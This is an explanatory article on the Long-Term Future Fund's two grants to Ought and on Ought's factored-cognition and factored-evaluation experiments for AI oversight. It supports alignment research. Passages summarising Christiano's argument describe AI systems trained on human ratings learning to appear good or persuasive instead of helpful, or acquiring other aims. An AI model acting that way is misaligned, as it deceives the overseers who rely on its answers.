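# The Long-Term Future Fund's Grants to Ought in 2018 and 2019

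## What Ought was trying to find out, and who was funding it

The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations and granted them to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It made two grants to Ought, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco, giving $10,000 in November 2018 and $50,000 in April 2019. Ought studied whether people, and eventually machines, can answer hard questions or check the answers by splitting the questions into small pieces. Both organisations belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out where money and effort do the most good. Some of the movement's donors regard advanced AI as a danger to humanity's future and pay for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

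The cognitive scientist Andreas Stuhlmüller founded Ought. According to Ought's team page, he had a PhD from MIT and had been a postdoctoral researcher in Noah Goodman's lab at Stanford. The same page also calls Jungwon Byun a cofounder, although she only joined in June 2019, as chief operating officer. In May 2018, the foundation Open Philanthropy described Ought in *Ought — General Support (2018)* as a new organisation with the tax status of a US charity.

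Machine learning does well where success is easy to measure or feedback comes quickly. Ought wanted to make AI equally useful for open-ended questions, such as which climate policies would work or what career to pursue, where answers can't be scored right away. At the end of 2018, Ought conceded that it had not made clear how much it was a research lab and how much it was aiming at a product (Ought, 2018).

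### Factored cognition

Ought's central idea was factored cognition, which means splitting a hard thinking task into small pieces and giving each to someone who sees little of the whole. In 2019, Ought began compiling a set of estimation questions, hoping to teach GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to do the splitting. One question was how many cells there are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a tiny frog from New Guinea. Ought's entry breaks this into two sub-questions, the volume of the frog and the volume of one of its cells, and divides the first answer by the second.

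Suppose that one person puts the frog at 10 cubic millimetres and another puts a cell at 1,000 cubic micrometres, both round numbers for illustration. A millimetre is 1,000 micrometres, so a cubic millimetre is a billion cubic micrometres and the frog takes up 10 billion of them. Then:

10,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000,000

The frog has about ten million cells. The two people who supplied the volumes didn't need to know what the numbers were for, and whoever did the division didn't need to know any biology. But someone had to see that dividing one volume by the other would answer the question. That person also had to assume that cells of roughly one size fill the whole body, which the others were in no position to check. Much of the difficulty of the original question now lies in choosing how to split it.

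Ought first worked on factored generation, which uses the pieces to produce an answer, as in this example. In March 2019 it switched to factored evaluation, which uses the pieces to judge an answer that someone else has produced. For example, one expert might say that the same frog has ten million cells, and another that it has ten billion. A judge who knows nothing about frogs can ask each expert for the volume of the frog and of a cell. If both say the frog is 10 cubic millimetres, they must disagree about the cell, which the second expert must have put at one cubic micrometre. A different judge can check that figure in a reference book without being told about the frog.

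### Why weak judges might supervise strong experts

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, made the case for this work in a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, whose *Ought* index page gives the date as 25 July 2019. He told readers that he was an interested party because he donated to Ought and sat on its board.

His argument starts from how machine-learning systems are trained, which is through many small adjustments that improve their score on a measurable objective. In the best case, the resulting system behaves like an expert who is paid according to that score. This is harmless in Go, because people want the system to win. For open-ended work, the obvious score is a person's rating of the answer. If that person can't judge the work of a system that knows far more than they do, which may well happen, training would reward whatever looks good to them.

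In a June 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller explained why the two usual ways of checking an expert both fail here. The first is to wait for results, but someone who asks which charity to support may wait ten years for the outcome and still find it hard to interpret. The second is to examine the expert's reasoning, but people delegate a question because they lack the knowledge to do that.

Factored evaluation is an attempt at a third approach. A judge compares two answers, one from an expert who is trying to help and one from an expert who is trying to mislead. The judge asks sub-questions, which both experts may also answer. If the judge cannot tell which sub-answer is better, another judge repeats the procedure on that sub-question, and this continues until the questions are simple enough to judge directly. If the misleading expert cannot win at any level, honesty is the best way for an expert to earn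 a high score. A developer could then use the judges' verdicts to train a system more capable than any of them. Christiano's best guess at a solution to alignment involved replacing the people in Ought's experiments with AI systems, and he wanted the experiments to work well at scale before such systems were strong enough to take part.

Christiano's argument assumes that training produces a system that pursues its score. He noted that a system might instead acquire some other aim during training, but he set that problem aside. Factored evaluation would improve the score without ruling that out. He also gave a reason for the research that does not depend on his view of alignment. It is easier to hire someone to run a conference that gets high approval ratings than one that helps participants get what they need. If AI systems inherit that bias, they will be better at persuading people than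 at helping them cope with long-term problems.

Institutions have always delegated work to people who know more than their employers. Economists have written a lot about how to pay such people, but they mostly assume that the quality of the work eventually becomes known, at least in part, as it does when a firm counts its profits. Institutions that work well tend to have experts they trust, a trusted person who can follow an expert's explanation, or outcomes they can observe. Ought was interested in the case where all of these are missing. This answers the charge that it was repeating known work, but it also means that Ought had few successful precedents to copy.

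The research draws on two proposals for training AI systems, iterated amplification and debate. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces iterated amplification, which is Christiano's proposal, with a person who has 15 minutes to answer a question and can hand tasks to 100 fast copies of themselves, each of whom might have 100 assistants in turn. A developer would train a machine-learning system to imitate the person working with their assistants, use copies of that system as the assistants in the next round, and repeat. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human decides which has made the better case. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Factored evaluation uses opposing experts, as debate does, and gives each disputed point to a fresh judge, much as amplification hands out sub-tasks.

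All of this depends on breaking thinking into pieces, which may not be possible for some important kinds of thinking. Stuhlmüller himself raised hard cases in 2018. A student who solves a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook uses concepts built up over weeks of easier exercises, and it is unclear how a crowd of strangers with 15 minutes each could replace that preparation. People stuck on a puzzle sometimes go to bed and see the solution the next morning. Someone judging a politician's claim may rely on impressions they cannot put into words.

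In principle the method has no such limit, since a chain of small questions can carry out any computation. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, demonstrated this in late 2018 with the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which one can write any program. Ought reported that once he had answered the questions needed to evaluate two small expressions, his recorded answers were enough to evaluate every later expression automatically. But Elkins knew the procedure before he began. Nobody has a procedure to give the people working on the textbook problem, so they would have to devise one together while each seeing only one small piece.

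Ought replied that the doubt could be tested with human participants, well before AI systems are strong enough. An experimenter can create an artificial expert by letting one participant read a long article that the judge is forbidden to read. Stuhlmüller hoped to learn which sorts of questions, "if any", the mechanism reliably works for. Christiano described restricted reading as a warm-up, an easier stand-in for knowledge that an expert cannot explain in reasonable time, so success would not show that the mechanism works in the harder case. Failure would also be ambiguous, because a handful of volunteers can complete only small trees of questions, while the full scheme relies on machines to work through enormous ones.

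### Who paid for the work

By the time of the fund's first grant, Ought already had larger backers. In May 2018 Open Philanthropy granted it $525,000, which, together with a separate grant from Christiano, was meant to pay for up to three new staff and one to three years of work. In July 2018 Ought reported that it was not actively seeking donations and was "primarily talent-constrained", meaning it lacked suitable people more than money. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, then added $225,000 over two years. In February 2020 Ought (2020) announced a further $3.8 million, most of it from Open Philanthropy and Christiano.

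| Funder | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | May 2018 | $525,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | second half of 2018 | $225,000 over two years |
| Long-Term Future Fund | November 2018 and April 2019 | $60,000 in total |
| Open Philanthropy | announced February 2020 | $2,593,333 |
| Paul Christiano | announced February 2020 | $900,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | announced February 2020 | $150,000 |
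| Survival and Flourishing Fund | announced February 2020 | $100,000 |

Christiano put Ought's spending in mid-2019 at around $1 million a year, so the Long-Term Future Fund's $60,000 would have covered about three weeks. That money became an even smaller share of Ought's funding over time. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Ought* entry, the Future Fund had given $5 million and Open Philanthropy over $3.1 million. This makes it very hard to credit any particular result of Ought's to the Long-Term Future Fund's money.

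The larger funders did not reach their views independently either. Open Philanthropy said it funded Ought partly because Christiano, one of its technical advisers, was excited by Ought's plan and it trusted his judgement. He had also devised the approach to alignment that Ought's work was meant to serve. Because one well-placed researcher influenced so much of the funding, the long list of donors is weaker evidence for the research than it looks.

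### The Long-Term Future Fund and its new managers

The fund was one of four within EA Funds, a donation platform that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) built in early 2017. People gave to a fund, often through a standing monthly donation, and its managers chose the recipients. CEA (2018) explained that donors seldom review standing donations, and that it seemed wasteful for each donor to repeat research that a few specialists could do for all of them.

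Until the summer of 2018 the Long-Term Future Fund had a single manager, Nick Beckstead, who also made grants for Open Philanthropy. The original plan was for him to fund good projects that Open Philanthropy could not support. He found fewer of these than he expected, partly because Open Philanthropy's budget for the area grew so quickly. He also thought extra hours were better spent on his main job, so he asked to step down. Meanwhile, CEA had begun to worry that drawing managers only from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, was narrowing the range of views behind the grants.

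A committee took over. CEA's *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* named Matt Fallshaw as chair and Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu as members. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser. CEA expected the committee to put more total effort into each decision, hear of more projects through its members' acquaintances, and have time to publish fuller explanations. It also moved the fund to three rounds a year and called the arrangement a pilot.

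Grants became smaller as soon as the committee took over from Beckstead. His last round, in EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018), included $488,994 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an established alignment group, and $174,021 for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. The committee's first round, in EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018), totalled $95,500, in grants of between $4,500 and $40,000. The total recovered in the next round after an unexpected donation of about $715,000, but the typical grant stayed small. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) reports $875,150 for 21 recipients, or roughly $42,000 each. In a later outside review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere found the new managers' grants more numerous and generally more speculative than Beckstead's, with more informative write-ups. Ought's grants were also small and its research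 was speculative, but in November 2018 the managers classed it with the established organisations.

The fund no longer exists. Its managers stepped back in August 2026, and EA Funds opened a Transformative AI Fund in its place. The announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, explains that the successor did not keep the old name because the fund's track record mostly reflected "particular people's judgement", and a new team would have to build its own record.

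## What the fund wrote about its two grants

The fund explained its first grant to Ought in four sentences. In November 2018, EA Funds described Ought as a nonprofit that wanted to apply ideas from AI alignment in the real world. The managers found its approach "interesting and worth trying" and its team strong. They gave only $10,000 because they understood that hiring was holding Ought back more than money was. They also wanted to present Ought as an example of the organisations they were likely to fund in future.

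The managers decided in a hurry because they wanted to finish before the end of the year, when many people choose where to donate. More than 50 smaller projects applied within a very short window. The managers would have liked to give these projects about $250,000, but they couldn't evaluate many of them in time and left about $24,500 of the available $120,000 unspent. EA Funds listed all five managers as the announcement's authors on the EA Forum, so it is unclear who had looked into Ought.

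In the April 2019 round, each write-up had a single author, usually the manager most enthusiastic about the grant. Matt Wage wrote the one for Ought, which received $50,000 this time. EA Funds listed the grant as an unrestricted donation, so Ought could spend it on any part of its work. Wage wrote that the reasoning was largely the same as before and pasted in the November text. His one new reason was that Ought got almost all its funding from "only two sources" and was trying to change that.

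The published dates are slightly inconsistent. EA Funds gives the first payout as 30 November 2018 on its own site and 29 November on the forum. It dates the payout of the "April" round to 21 March 2019, but in its April forum post the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) still described every grant as a recommendation that CEA had to check. The managers recommended $923,150 in that post. The total later fell by $48,000 because of two grants to other applicants. CEA turned down one, and a private donor paid for the other while CEA was still considering it.

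At the spending rate Christiano estimated in mid-2019, the first grant would have paid for about 4 days of Ought's work and the second for about 18. Ought's tax filings, which the news organisation ProPublica republishes in *Ought Inc*, allow a closer estimate. Ought's tax year ends in February, so the two grants fell in different tax years.

| | November 2018 | April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant to Ought | $10,000 | $50,000 |
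| Total for the round | $95,500 | $875,150 |
| Ought's share of the round | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| Ought's spending that tax year | $546,024 | $1,183,867 |
| Days of spending the grant could pay for | 7 | 15 |

### The approach and the team

"Worth trying" was a fair description of research that nobody had yet tested properly. By July 2018 Ought had tried factored cognition only informally, with one person at a time, and in December it still called its experiments exploratory. But the managers never mentioned factored cognition by name or said what they found promising about it. Ought switched to factored evaluation in the month of the second payout, but Wage's write-up doesn't show whether he knew about the switch or thought it mattered.

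The managers gave no evidence for the strength of the team either. They said more about Ozzie Gooen, who received $20,000 in the November round for a forecasting platform, citing his experience building an earlier tool, Guesstimate, and their conversations with him. Gooen had also built the first version of Ought's web app as a contractor, but the managers did not say whether they had asked him about Ought.

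At that point the team consisted largely of Stuhlmüller, an interim head of operations, several contractors and an engineer who had just joined. Its record was mixed. One project, which tried to predict the judgements people reach after thinking for a long time, had taken about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time. Ought reported that the scientific gain was small for the work involved, and planned to review future collaborations every month. Publishing such failures makes a team easier to trust, but it doesn't prove that the team is strong.

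### Hiring and money

The evidence better supports what the managers wrote about hiring. In the first half of 2018, Ought looked for web developers, research engineers, researchers and a chief operating officer. By July it had considered 117 potential hires, including people it decided not to contact, but had not hired a full-time employee for any of these roles. In November it hired Derek Elkins as a research engineer after considering about 70 candidates. It had also considered about 60 people for chief operating officer and brought four in for interviews, but had not filled that role by the end of the year.

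Ought explained in July that it had set a high bar for hiring and, until recently, had not spent much time on recruiting. More money would have done little to change either, at least in the short run. The contractors had let Ought build software, but it regretted not having a stable team.

By March 2019 the same argument was weaker. According to ProPublica, Ought had net assets of $292,751 at the end of February, enough to cover about three months of the following year's spending, which was set to more than double. Net assets don't include money that a donor has informally promised, so Ought may have been more secure than this suggests. Still, it would soon need to raise a lot of money, which was a good reason for a larger grant, but Wage didn't mention it. He repeated the sentence explaining why the grant was small, although the new grant was five times as large as the first.

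The sentence is defensible if "small" means small for the round, since the unexpected donation before the April round had enlarged the fund and Ought's share of the money fell by almost half. However, the managers had originally justified the small grant by Ought's limited need for money, which doesn't depend on the fund's size. The most likely explanation for the increase is that they had more to spend. In November they had given the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) four times as much as Ought, and in April they gave each $50,000. Wage did not say how they chose the amount for Ought.

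### Relying on two funders

Ought's funding was concentrated from the start. Civic Intelligence's *Ought Inc*, a summary of Ought's first tax filing, lists all of the $118,275 Ought received up to February 2018 as two gifts from a single donor, under the placeholder name "Mr. Distinguished Donor".

Wage did not name the two sources. Open Philanthropy and Christiano are the obvious guess, since both had backed Ought by mid-2018 and remained its main donors, but one of the two could also be the Future of Life Institute. Ought's income in the year to February 2019 was $809,500. If Ought recorded the institute's full $225,000 grant and Open Philanthropy's $525,000 grant in that year, the two grants made up 93% of its income.

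A year later, Ought still depended on a few donors. Open Philanthropy and Christiano provided about 92% of the $3.8 million that Ought announced in February 2020. Open Philanthropy's part included $260,000 through a partnership with Effective Giving and the donor Ben Delo. If this money is credited to those partners instead, the share falls to 85%. Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had also become donors by then, but there is no sign that the Long-Term Future Fund's grant influenced them.

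The new reason was therefore sound, but $50,000 was only about 4% of Ought's spending the following year, so losing either of the main donors would have hurt almost as badly as before. The grant could have had some value as a second opinion, because Open Philanthropy and Christiano were not independent of each other. It would have been more useful in that role if Wage had explained how the fund reached its view.

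### Ought as an example to other applicants

The wish to hold Ought up as an example is the hardest reason to assess. Even a very small grant can show applicants what a funder likes, so this reason at least fits the $10,000. But the managers did not say which of Ought's features they wanted to see more of. They listed it with MIRI under established organisations, although the period covered by its first tax filing began only in September 2017 and Open Philanthropy had called it new in May 2018. The head of a young research group might have taken the grant as encouragement, or concluded that the group would need an office and half a million dollars from another donor before the fund would support it.

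In the April round, Ought, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) were the only recipients of unrestricted donations. Almost all the other recipients were individuals with a particular project, such as a workshop, a series of videos or a period of independent study. Five months after the first grant, there was little sign that it had attracted more organisations like Ought, if that was what the managers had hoped.

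### What Open Philanthropy had written

Open Philanthropy had published a fuller case for its own $525,000 grant. It considered Ought's line of research important and neglected. Besides trusting Christiano's judgement, it thought that Ought's plan was flexible and that Stuhlmüller would notice problems and adjust. It also listed some "minor indications" that Ought was well run: Ought had a link to Noah Goodman at Stanford and a place in StartX, a start-up accelerator, and Stuhlmüller had already built prototypes and given talks on the work. None of this is strong evidence, but an outsider can check most of it.

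The foundation also wrote that it expected Ought to hire up to four people by 2020. Daniel Dewey, who investigated the grant, planned to speak to Stuhlmüller once a year and review whatever Ought had published. He would ask about progress in hiring, research, software and testing, and whether other researchers were building on the work or any important plans had changed. He expected to lean strongly towards renewal if the research impressed the foundation and its technical advisers; academic papers would be a bonus.

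Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $1,000,000 over two years in November 2019 and another $1,593,333 in 2020, but it did not publish Dewey's findings when it announced these grants. According to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)*, the pros and cons were much the same as in its earlier write-ups, and the combined judgements of a committee determined the amount. The 2018 questions are useful for assessing Ought, but they don't show how Open Philanthropy answered them.

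It would be unfair to expect the same from five volunteers giving away a fiftieth of the money. Four sentences were probably enough for a $10,000 grant. The brevity is harder to excuse for $50,000, since EA Funds published much longer explanations of smaller grants in the same round. For example, Oliver Habryka wrote at length about a $30,000 grant to Alex Turner, a doctoral student. He said he doubted that Turner's research topic would lead to much progress on the central problems, and that he would not have recommended the grant without the support of other researchers he trusted. The managers had warned that the length of each write-up depended on how much time its author had, and Wage's other entries were also short.

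### Whether larger funders would have found Ought anyway

After the April round, critics on the EA Forum objected that larger funders would have found Ought, MIRI and CFAR without the fund's help. They argued that many donors used the fund to reach small projects they could not find or assess themselves, and didn't need it to support organisations that publicly ask for donations.

The objection is especially strong in Ought's case. Open Philanthropy had already found Ought, and gave it another $1 million about eight months after the fund's second payout. Before the second grant, a commenter on the forum copy of the November announcement had argued that established organisations usually struggle to grow and hire quickly enough, while small, untested projects lack money. The commenter put the shortfall for small new projects at over $1 million, and one of the managers replied that they basically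 agreed. The managers themselves said Ought's main problem was hiring, so extra money should have made less difference there than at a small project with no funding.

The fund could reasonably reply that it had never promised to support only small projects. In their November announcement, the managers estimated that they could give such projects about $800,000 a year. Assuming a 40:60 split between small projects and established organisations, they expected to give away about $2 million in all, so donors who read the announcement had no reason to be surprised by grants to established organisations. In the April round, the three established organisations received $250,000, which was 29% of the money and less than half the share assumed in November.

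The first grant also did not take money from a small project at the time, because the managers ran out of time to evaluate applications before they ran out of funds, though they could have kept the $10,000 for the next round. The reply shows only that the grants were consistent with the fund's policy. It gives no reason to think that Ought did anything with the $60,000 that it would not have done otherwise. Wage comes closer to answering the critics with the point about diversification, which makes Ought's dependence on large funders a reason to give, but the size of the grant again weakens the argument.

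### Later reviews

In 2021 Sempere reviewed the grants from both rounds, at Gooen's suggestion. By then the recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each recipient, followed up with a few, and judged how the results compared with what one might have expected. He kept the search brief because he hoped to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fraction of the time.

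| Sempere's rating | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants did at least as well as expected, which is a little under half, or nearly two thirds excluding the six on which Sempere found very little information. He described a success rate of 30 to 40%, which disappointed him at first, though he thought it might be about right for a fund that takes risks. He also warned against treating a lack of information as failure, since some recipients turned out to have done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

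None of this shows how Ought did, because Sempere kept his ratings of individual grants private. He worried that a mistaken or negative verdict could hurt the people concerned. He published only two ratings as examples, on Robert Miles's videos about AI alignment and a community centre in Moscow. He also left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest, and did not name them. Different combinations of grants add up to $287,900, the total for the six grants with very little information, so those six could include both of Ought's grants or neither.

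The fund does not appear to have published an assessment of either grant. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done a review like his. The second grant to Ought would have been a natural occasion for a brief assessment, but Wage wrote nothing about what Ought had done since November. In the same round, Habryka did report on an earlier grant to Orpheus Lummis, who had used it to organise a meeting on AI safety and was applying again. Habryka had seen positive testimonials and was happy with the result.

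## What the experiments with people found

In December 2018, three months before the second payout, Ought published an account of two sets of experiments with volunteers. One used Mosaic, a web app that shows each participant one piece of a larger question. The other used Relay, in which people worked on the same puzzle one after another.

### Mosaic and Relay

Over about two months, Ought held seven one-hour Mosaic sessions online, each with 7 to 10 people from organisations such as OpenAI and MIRI. In six sessions, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam. Each participant saw one question at a time and usually had 90 seconds to answer it or split it into sub-questions for the others.

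The groups finished only a few of the questions they tried. Ought estimated that a reading question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when split up, which is at least six times as long. Ought blamed the one-hour sessions for the unfinished questions, which suggests that its estimate refers to elapsed time. Several people worked at once, so the total working time may have been even higher.

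Some of the delay came from the set-up. The 90-second limit made participants frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how many characters each person could read and write. It also added "oracles", participants who know all the background and answer some sub-questions directly when others could obviously have split them further. This saves a lot of time, but the experimenters have to guess correctly which sub-questions are easy. Ought was confident that its participants could learn to answer SAT questions reliably with more practice and time. Stuhlmüller acknowledged that the early participants already knew the research, so other people might find it harder.

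In Relay, each player spent ten minutes on a programming puzzle from the website Project Euler, then left their notes and code for the next player. Ought reported that 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles. They worked for about 47 hours in all and solved four of the puzzles. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans 2020), a later write-up of the experiment, gives slightly higher totals and estimates that a player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve a puzzle.

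Solving four puzzles out of 40 is a less poor result than it sounds, because many relays stopped before one person would have finished. The average puzzle got seven attempts, or 70 minutes, and 15 of the 40 got fewer than five attempts. Even so, one person spending 90 minutes on each puzzle could have solved about 31 in the 47 hours the relays took in total. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are "probably" less efficient, because they had not made a rigorous comparison.

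Differences in skill make the result harder to interpret. Some players could not have solved these puzzles even on their own, so a relay might fail because of a weak player rather than because the work was split. A relay might also succeed only because a very strong player solved the whole puzzle in one turn. To separate the effect of skill from the effect of splitting the work, Ought would have had to give similar players the same puzzles to solve alone.

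One chain of 41 players never reached the right answer, probably because of a faulty line of code that no player found in their ten-minute turn. A player recalled opening ten-page documents and spending the whole turn reading them. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Factored cognition is supposed to work this way, but an earlier player had to understand the puzzle well enough to write that step.

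Ought called both sets of experiments "exploratory". It ran them to improve its software, strategies and choice of questions, and did not expect them to provide much evidence for or against factored cognition. The label was fair, since neither set had a comparison group. But the label also meant that Ought could blame any failure on the set-up. Goldhaber later said he couldn't tell whether the puzzles, the teams or the software had caused Relay's poor results.

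### From producing answers to judging them

Ought gave four reasons for switching from factored generation to factored evaluation in March 2019:

- Some experts, including machine-learning systems, can already give good answers, so there is no point in rebuilding those answers from small pieces.
- Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as with a completed sudoku.
- Factored generation needed enormous trees of sub-questions for any interesting task. Ought could shrink them by letting experts answer whole branches while an adversary chose which branches to test, but that was already close to factored evaluation.
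- Factored generation gives a machine-learning system examples to copy. A system that cannot copy them exactly also needs a measure of which mistakes are worse, and a judge's verdicts can provide one.

Ought tested the new approach with a game about album reviews from the music website Pitchfork. The main question might be what the reviewer thinks of the album. The judge can read at most 650 characters, much less than the full review. Two experts, one honest and one trying to mislead, have read the whole review. Neither can misquote it or lie about where a quotation appears, so the judge has some facts to rely on.

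The judge can ask up to six questions before choosing, and each question starts a new round with a new judge. If every judge asked all six, there would be 6 new judges at the first level, 36 at the second and 216 at the third. The game ends only if the judges at the bottom choose without asking anything.

The trees therefore became too large again. In one extreme case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without settling the main question. Ought then introduced a version in which the experts agree on one branch to explore and concede the others. This let games finish but left most of the argument unexamined.

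Ought had also hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win. But many of their strategies relied on the particular rules of the game or on features of album reviews, and Ought decided that a few people needed to work on the problem steadily. *Progress update October 2019* (2019) reports that more than 60 participants were working a total of over 150 hours a week, about three times the total for all seven Mosaic sessions in 2018. But Ought wrote that month that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably on these reviews. It gave no figure for how often the judges chose the honest answer.

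### The claim-tree study

One suggested strategy was to have the experts write out their whole argument in a standard format before anyone judged it. William Saunders, who had joined Ought as a research intern in May 2019, was among those who proposed it. He and five colleagues tested a version of it in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which Ought published in January 2020.

An Ought employee read a Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The employee had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The employee then built a claim tree, with subclaims to support the main claim and quotations to support the subclaims. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

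The judges never saw the review. Some saw the quotations for one subclaim and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others assumed all the subclaims were true and estimated how likely the main claim was. Ought also tested simpler versions, with the claim alone (depth 0) or with quotations but no subclaims (depth 1). It collected 2,722 judgements and analysed 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones.

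Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed. This rule suited Ought, which cared more about rejecting false claims than about recognising true ones. But a true claim has more chances to be rejected as its tree grows. If judges passed each sound step 90% of the time, independently of the others, a tree with four sound steps would pass only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

At depth 2, the judges accepted 10 of the true claims and rejected 14. They accepted 1 false claim and rejected 24. Ought used three standard measures:

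- Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true: 10 ÷ (10 + 1) = 0.91.
- Recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted: 10 ÷ (10 + 14) = 0.42.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were correct: (10 + 24) ÷ 49 = 0.69.

Someone who answered "false" every time would be right about 25 of the 49 claims, an accuracy of 0.51. The judges were right about nine more. This is some evidence that people can evaluate an argument in pieces, but the judges also rejected more than half of the true claims.

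The result is weaker than it looks because Ought chose two settings after seeing the data. At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their estimates by taking a percentile. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%. A step passed if its combined estimate was above a threshold. Ought picked the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 0.80.

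At depth 2 these were the 1st percentile and 23%. Since each step had seven or eight judgements on average, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest one. A single very doubtful judge could therefore sink a claim. With so many combinations to choose from, some were bound to fit these 49 trees partly by luck, and they would probably do worse on new ones. Other settings gave lower accuracy on the same data:

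| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Correct out of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 34 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 33 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 29 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 27 |

With the last of these settings, the judges beat the constant answer "false" by only two claims.

The lowest judgement probably worked best because the judges were too generous. They disagreed widely, but their average estimate for a step was usually above 50%, even when the claim was false. Some false claims were also hard to rebut. One was that a film featured high-school activists, supported by quotations that called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review and did not fit into a 200-character rebuttal.

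The comparison between depths matters more for Ought's larger plan, which relies on bigger trees allowing judges to check harder claims. Ought again fitted the settings separately for each depth:

| Depth | True claims accepted | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | False claims rejected | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 23 | 0 | 26 | 51 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 | 16 | 2 | 24 | 51 | 0.65 |
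| 2 | 10 | 14 | 1 | 24 | 49 | 0.69 |

Ought said it had restricted its analysis to 49 trees, but the figures for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51. They seem to include two trees, one with a true claim and one with a false claim, that had too few judgements at some step. Without those trees, the judges at depth 1 would have been right about 31 to 33 claims out of 49, compared with 34 at depth 2. Ought acknowledged that its results didn't show a significant difference between depths 1 and 2. Some of the depth-2 judges could also read more text, which gave them a slight advantage.

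Ought listed several other flaws. The employees who wrote the claims knew what the experiment was for and chose claims that suited depth-2 trees. Some participants judged several steps of the same tree. Ought adjusted the instructions along the way and had not registered its analysis in advance. Evans (2020) announced the study on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* and repeated Ought's verdict that the method was "brittle", even for arguments of one to five steps.

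### Which of this the grants could have supported

Mosaic came before both grants. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) shows that a prototype existed by July 2018. Relay ran from September to November 2018, so it was over or nearly over when the first $10,000 arrived. At least some of the Mosaic sessions were also over or nearly over by then. The album-review game and the claim-tree study took place mostly or entirely after the second payout.

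The fund's money could have gone towards either of these, but nobody can trace it to one experiment. The second grant, of $50,000, was unrestricted. Even if Ought's accounts showed that this money had paid the judges, Ought might have paid them with Open Philanthropy's money without the grant and cut something else. Ought thanked the fund in its October 2019 list of new donors, but the claim-tree study credits "many donors" and names only the Future of Life Institute.

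### Wentworth's criticism

In August 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth attacked the approach, which he called problem factorization. He called his post a rant and warned that it was deliberately one-sided and less kind than his considered view. He argued that anyone who has worked at a company of more than a dozen people knows how badly people split up intellectual work. In his view, coordination is difficult even when everyone means well, and a huge tree of assistants would be an infinite bureaucracy.

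Wentworth also compared combining a non-expert's goals with an expert's knowledge to a business owner and a lawyer writing a contract together. The owner knows what the contract is for and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who was also a legal expert would usually write a better contract. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, and he saw no good general solution. The example is about how well-meaning people fall short when they work together, so it is less directly relevant to Ought's game, in which one expert tries to deceive.

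Wentworth took Relay as confirmation. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the puzzle alone. Wentworth said this account basically matched the official write-up, but Goldhaber and Evans also describe a puzzle on which players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. Wentworth recalled hearing about an upcoming Ought experiment in the summer of 2019 and expecting it to fail. That experiment can't have been Relay, which had ended the previous November.

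Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had made a clearer prediction before anyone played. He expected a relay to take over 50 times as long as one person on an especially hard puzzle, or more than 1,500 ten-minute turns. But he was more hopeful than Wentworth about factored cognition with AI systems. He argued that copies of one AI system could share their organisation's goals, which employees often don't. Developers would need to work out a good procedure only once for all the copies, and they could use far more copies than any organisation has staff.

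Wentworth accepted the point about procedures but thought that, if so much depended on it, testing it on people should be a high priority. He doubted that scale would help, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment and was also sceptical of the scheme, objected that economists mostly attribute inefficiency in firms to people's conflicting interests. Wentworth replied that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who wanted the same thing.

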